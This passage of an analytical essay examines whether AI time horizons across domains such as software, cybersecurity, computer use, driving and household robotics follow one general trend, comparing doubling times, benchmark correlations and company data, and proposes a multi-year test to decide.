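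The order of the categories does not fit the training explanation well. A program can test infrastructure code more easily than judge a written summary, yet agents did better at communication. Readers may accept a slightly flawed summary, while a small flaw can make serving code useless. The low rate for training environments fits better, since it is hard to tell whether such an environment is sound, as Redwood Research notes.

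### Ranking the explanations

For computer use, the best-supported explanation is that people take many quick steps a minute, and an agent can go wrong on any of them. This can produce a gap of about the right size, and it predicts that the ratio between the horizons will stay roughly constant. The next most important cause is probably that agents have difficulty checking their own work, which matches their failures on OSWorld 2.0. Researchers could test how much this matters by showing agents the grading script's result while they work. Measurement may contribute a factor of a few. Poor clicking was important in 2024 but now explains little of the gap.

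In driving, the required reliability matters most, since the 99% horizon is only a small fraction of the 50% horizon. Measurement is the second factor. METR's trend followed Tesla and left out Waymo, which may explain much of why progress appears slow. Human speed is not a factor, since a person and a self-driving car take about the same time to drive the same road.

For judgment tasks, the leading explanation is that success is hard to check, which limits both training and the agent's ability to correct itself. Missing context is a close second, and may matter most for tasks such as designing an evaluation for a particular organisation. Perception plays no part in scoring a written argument. The number of steps is an unlikely cause, since a model can give its score in a single answer and still be wrong.

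## Judging whether similar doubling times show one general trend

In METR's July 2025 comparison, horizons in software, mathematics, programming contests and science questions doubled every two to six months. That is a wide range, because a horizon that doubles every two months grows 64-fold in a year, while one that doubles every six months grows 4-fold. The ratio between the horizons of two domains at opposite ends of the range would change by a factor of 16 in one year and 256 in two.

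A forecaster can apply the rate measured on software to work that nobody has tested, such as nursing or management, if AI capability follows one general trend, but not if progress in each domain depends on how much developers work on that domain.

### The rates side by side

The table gives 50% horizons, except for AISI's estimate, which is for 80%.

| Domain | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Period | Data and main weakness |
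|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software, long trend | 6.4 months | 3.6 times | Since 2019 | Timed people for most tasks |
| Software, latest estimate | 3.6 months | 10 times | Reported November 2026 | Press figure; METR had just changed the tasks |
| Competition mathematics | About 3 months | 16 times | Up to spring 2025 | Human times assumed from the contest's time limit |
| Cybersecurity (AISI) | 4.7 months | 6 times | Late 2024 to February 2026 | Timed experts for about a third of tasks |
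| Cybersecurity (Lyptus Research) | 5.7 months | 4 times | Since 2024 | Human times partly estimated |
| Computer use | 3.5 to 4.5 months | 6 to 11 times | April 2024 to summer 2026 | Slope uncertain; two different benchmarks |
| Simulated household chores | 4 to 7 months | 3 to 8 times | Eleven months up to 2026 | Two results; slope assumed |
| Driving (Tesla) | 14 to 20 months | 1.5 to 1.8 times | 2022 to spring 2026 | Volunteers' reports; leaves out Waymo |

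Apart from driving and the long software trend, the estimated doubling times are between 3 and 7 months. But the estimates cover different years, and the software doubling time fell by almost half between the long trend and the latest estimate. Two domains may therefore have different doubling times because they were measured over different periods.

The table also leaves out some domains. Video has no valid horizon, almost nobody has timed people on the tasks that real robots attempt, and METR's judgment tasks produced no horizon. If domains where AI improves slowly are also harder to measure, the table makes progress look more uniform than it is.

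### How the slope sets the growth rate

Part of the agreement may come from the slope β, which researchers had to assume for several domains. For a task of fixed length t that a model cannot guess, METR's formula becomes:

ln(odds of success) = β × (log2 h − log2 t)

Since t stays the same between two dates, only the odds and the horizon h change:

number of doublings = gain in ln(odds) / β

Suppose that AI improves equally in three domains, with ln(odds) of success rising by 2 a year, which multiplies the odds by 7.4. The horizon then doubles every 1.5 months in a domain with a slope of 0.25 (METR's cut-off), every 3.6 months with a slope of 0.6 (like METR's software tasks), and every 8.4 months with a slope of 1.4 (as on LiveCodeBench).

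One general trend could therefore produce very different doubling times, and similar doubling times don't prove that AI improved equally fast. On programming contests, a doubling time of at most six months and a slope of 1.4 mean that ln(odds) rose by at least 2.8 a year. On software, a doubling time of four months and a slope of 0.6 mean that it rose by 1.8 a year. AI was therefore improving at least one and a half times as fast on contest problems, despite the similar doubling times.

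METR used the slope from software tasks to estimate the doubling time on OSWorld. If the true slope were 1, that estimate would be 40% too short. Rough measurements for two strong models on OSWorld 2.0 gave slopes of 0.5 to 0.6, which lends METR's assumption some support.

### Shared inputs

The best reason to expect a general trend is that the same few models hold the records in most of these domains. When a company trains a larger model with more computing power, that model is usually better at mathematics, programming and using a desktop.

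*METR Time Horizons*, an essay from early 2026, cites a finding that computing power and time horizons had historically both grown three- to fourfold a year. From 2024, horizons grew about tenfold a year, and Epoch AI's broader index of capabilities also began to rise about twice as fast as before. This shared timing is good evidence that the speed-up extended beyond METR's tasks.

This is weaker evidence that the speed-up reached every domain, because the essay attributes the speed-up largely to reinforcement learning, which favours tasks whose results can be checked. Companies could expand this training quickly because it had used only a small share of their computing power. The essay predicted a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once the training took up a sizeable share. In November 2026 METR reported a doubling time of 3.6 months, almost the same as the essay's 3.5, so the slowdown has not yet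 appeared in software.

OpenAI has since published figures that separate the two kinds of training. They measure how well its models predict text after pretraining, the general stage that should benefit every domain. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that the figures barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Over the same period, the software horizon rose from 4 minutes to about 6 hours, judging by Lee's figures. So nearly all of that 90-fold growth at OpenAI came from later training, which companies can direct at particular skills.

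Pretraining has improved again since GPT-5.3. If better pretraining benefits all domains, the lagging ones should start to improve faster. Toby Ord suspects that the flat stretch in OpenAI's figures is a measurement artefact, and OpenAI admits that it tested on little text. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's explanation but does not rule it out.

METR's observation that no domain was improving more slowly than exponentially is weak evidence for one general trend. Growth with any constant doubling time is exponential, whether that time is Tesla's 20 months or the three months in competition mathematics. METR also kept only the models that set a new record, so a year without progress would appear as a gap between points, never as a fall.

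Computer use is better evidence of a general trend, though it is only one domain. Its time horizon was initially about 50 times shorter than software's and was still 40 to 80 times shorter in autumn 2026, so the two horizons grew at about the same rate for a year and a half.

### Benchmark scores that rise together

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI works out the benchmarks' relative difficulty from the results of models tested on several of them. Nguyen and Fithian note that the index, unlike a time horizon, does not translate ability into human time. This makes it harder to interpret but allows it to include benchmarks for which nobody has timed people.

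A single scale is useful only if a model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* tests this with principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation between models, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most of what remains.

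The first component captured about half of the variation. Its weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.19 for the hardest FrontierMath problems to 0.30 for GPQA Diamond, so it looks like general capability. But the 12 benchmarks that make up 80% of its weight mostly test knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. They do not include OSWorld, Video-MME or any test of driving or robot arms. The component is therefore weakest as evidence for the domains where a general trend is most in doubt.

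OSWorld and Video-MME fall on opposite sides of the second component. Models that score high on it are good at computer use and other agent tasks relative to their general level, and poor at video and very hard mathematics. The top five were all Claude models and the bottom five were all from OpenAI, which Epoch AI thinks reflects Anthropic's decision to concentrate on agents. The component is only borderline significant, and Epoch AI filled in missing scores from similar models, which may make the benchmarks look more alike than they are.

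Epoch AI describes two worlds that could produce such data. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability determines success on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves the model at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but companies pay to improve each one because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees the second component and companies' heavy spending on specialised training data as some evidence for the contingent world, but considers neither decisive.

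If money ran short, neglected domains in the deep world would still benefit from work on the others, while in the contingent world progress would stop in any domain that companies stopped funding.

Epoch AI has also compared pairs of benchmarks to see how similarly they rank models. The median rank correlation was 0.73, where 1 means identical rankings. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for those in different categories.

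Much of this may come from the passage of time. Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark, because later models are better at nearly everything. A 2025 model would outscore a 2019 model across tests even if a separate team had produced the gains on each one. Comparing only models released within a few months of each other would remove much of this effect.

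Rank correlations also don't measure how fast horizons grow. Suppose five successive models have software horizons of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours, and driving horizons of 10, 11, 12, 13 and 14 hours. The rank correlation is 1, although the software horizon grows sixteenfold and the driving horizon by 40%.

Researchers have disagreed about how many separate abilities the scores reflect. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, Burnell and colleagues found three in 2023 (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling), while Ilic found one the same year. The idea of a general factor comes from psychology. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) stresses that psychologists use "general intelligence" to mean correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities. A model's ability to do many things is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a general factor.

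Results from spring 2026 suggest that a jump in performance can be partly specific to a domain. Claude Mythos Preview did far better than the trend on AISI's cybersecurity tasks and reached the edge of what METR's software tasks could measure. But Marcus points out in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that it was not far off the trend on the Epoch index. If an improvement in one general ability had caused the jump, the index should have jumped too. METR's estimate for the model was too uncertain to show how large the software jump was, so the evidence for a jump comes mainly from AISI's results.

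### Driving and the choice of benchmarks

Tesla's horizon doubles several times more slowly than any of the others, which counts against a trend that covers all of AI. It counts less against a trend among general-purpose models, because Tesla's system is specialised for driving. But the simulated household robots are specialised too, and they have improved about as fast as AI has on software tasks, so we cannot tell from driving alone whether specialised systems generally improve more slowly.

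The benchmark rows of the table may over-represent domains that were about to improve quickly. A domain where AI scores stayed near zero for years would be unlikely to have a popular benchmark with scores for many models, as METR required.

Only computer use and household chores started far behind software and grew at a comparable rate, and the results for chores cover less than a year. Two cases are too few to show that domains that start far behind generally grow about as fast as software.

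### Slower growth without written reasoning

A general trend could also be much slower than the software trend. Most recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. *Think Fast*, a June 2026 paper, measured time horizons for models that answered without this written reasoning. Their horizon doubled about once a year, with doubling times from 246 to 387 days depending on the category.

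These rates are slower and more alike than METR's. A horizon that doubles every 246 days grows by a factor of 2.8 in a year, and one that doubles every 387 days grows by a factor of 1.9. The fastest category's yearly growth factor would therefore be only 1.5 times the slowest's, compared with 16 times for METR's range.

If this slower rate is the common one, lagging domains will take much longer to reach software's present level. Fiftyfold growth would take four to six years at the rates in *Think Fast*, compared with just under two at the faster rate.

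The result would also fit a mixture of the two views, in which a general ability improves at a similar, modest pace across categories and written reasoning adds further growth on problems a model can work through in text. A robot with a quarter of a second to catch a falling ruler has no time for written reasoning, so it could not use that extra growth. This is only a conjecture, because slow growth without written reasoning does not show that time horizons in a domain such as robotics will grow at the same rate.

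### Growth on real work

Records of AI use inside companies provide the most direct challenge to extending the benchmark trend. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* estimates 41- and 33-fold gaps between benchmarks and real tasks at Google and OpenAI. It derives the benchmark horizons, about six and nine hours, from a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon on METR's tasks doubles with every five points on the Epoch index. According to Naam, the original *AI 2027* scenario, a forecast of very rapid AI progress, overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

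If it stayed constant, a 33-fold gap would only be a delay of five doublings, or about a year and a half at one doubling every 3.6 months. Naam's more important claim is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's 80% horizon rose much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark extrapolations did. METR raised this question in 2025, when it said it did not know whether real tasks were harder by a constant factor or whether performance on them was also improving at a different rate.

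The answer depends heavily on the success rate. The table fits METR's curve to the success rates that OpenAI published for March and October, treating the tasks in the two groups as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | |
| Slope | 0.69 | 0.46 | |
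| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 50% horizon grew almost as fast as horizons on benchmarks, while the 80% horizon hardly grew. The agents' odds of success improved more on longer tasks, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and moved the 80% point further below the 50% point. Naam's 80% figures may therefore be right without showing that progress on real work is slow in general. The same split may exist on benchmarks. One reader of *METR Time Horizons* said that the 80% horizons on METR's chart had returned to their older, slower trend after OpenAI's o3, while others said that the 50% horizons had not.

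The 19-month doubling time is fragile because the calculation extrapolates to tasks about ten times shorter than those in the shorter group. If the October success rate on tasks of two to four hours had been 48% instead of 46%, the 80% horizon would have been 26 minutes and the doubling time seven months. OpenAI's full results include shorter tasks and would allow a more reliable estimate.

The changing mix of jobs that OpenAI warned of is another source of error. The success rates understate progress if researchers now give agents harder jobs, and overstate it if researchers have learned which jobs agents do well.

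Those who expect rapid progress cite the benchmarks. *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, in which Hanania discusses Naam's chart, quotes a critic who argues that METR's horizons, the Epoch index and RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, all show exponential growth. The three measures are not independent, because METR's software tasks include tasks from RE-Bench. They also share the weakness Naam describes, since all three consist largely of well-defined tasks with checkable results.

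A stronger reply comes from unreleased models. METR's researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic for a study of the company's internal data, published on 5 November. Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). METR estimated that the use of AI in research caused about 80% of the acceleration. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could be read as showing one jump at Claude Mythos Preview on an otherwise unchanged trend, but that the internal models rule this out.

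Naam replies that part of Anthropic's gain came from catching up with its rivals. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. Outsiders cannot settle this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the report "is missing too much".

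Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the acceleration also applies only to tasks that are easy to measure. METR acknowledged that the index could overstate improvement for this reason. AI could be improving twice as fast on such tests while its 80% horizon on everyday research work barely moves. If both findings hold up, they count against one general trend, because AI would be improving at different rates on easily checked work and messy work inside the same companies.

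### A test that could decide

Researchers could test the two views by following several slow domains for at least two years. Good choices would include computer use, handling objects by hand, judgment tasks and a skill that AI companies have little reason to train. In each domain, several suitably skilled people would attempt every task while being timed, and the researchers would record failures too. They would then run each new frontier model on the same tasks and publish the result for every task, so that anyone could measure how fast time horizons grow.

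| Measurement | If there is one general trend | If each domain has its own trend |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in ln(odds) | Similar in every domain | Largest where companies train most |
| The skill that nobody trains for | Improves along with the rest | Improves little |
| A model that jumps in one domain | Jumps in the others as well | Jumps only where its developer worked |
| Models released in the same quarter | Rank in a similar order everywhere | Rank differently in each domain |

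The study has to last that long because horizons are hard to measure precisely. METR's confidence intervals are often wide enough for an estimate to be off by a factor of two. If the first estimate is too high by that much and the last too low, or the reverse, the measured growth will be wrong by a factor of four.

A horizon that doubles every four months grows 8-fold in a year, and one that doubles every 12 months grows 2-fold. With errors of that size, the first could be measured as anything from 2-fold to 32-fold and the second as anything up to 8-fold, so the ranges overlap. After two years the true figures are 64-fold and 4-fold, and the ranges meet only at 16-fold. The tasks would have to be long enough to measure this growth, so a domain that starts with a two-minute horizon would need tasks that take several hours.

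Finding a skill that the models haven't been trained on would be the hardest part. Epoch AI, which proposes a similar check with a single unusual benchmark, points out that outsiders don't know what companies have trained their models on. It also suspects that benchmarks attract attention when the best models do badly on them, which would make AI look less general than it is. The researchers would therefore need to choose their domains before seeing any scores and keep the tasks private until the end.
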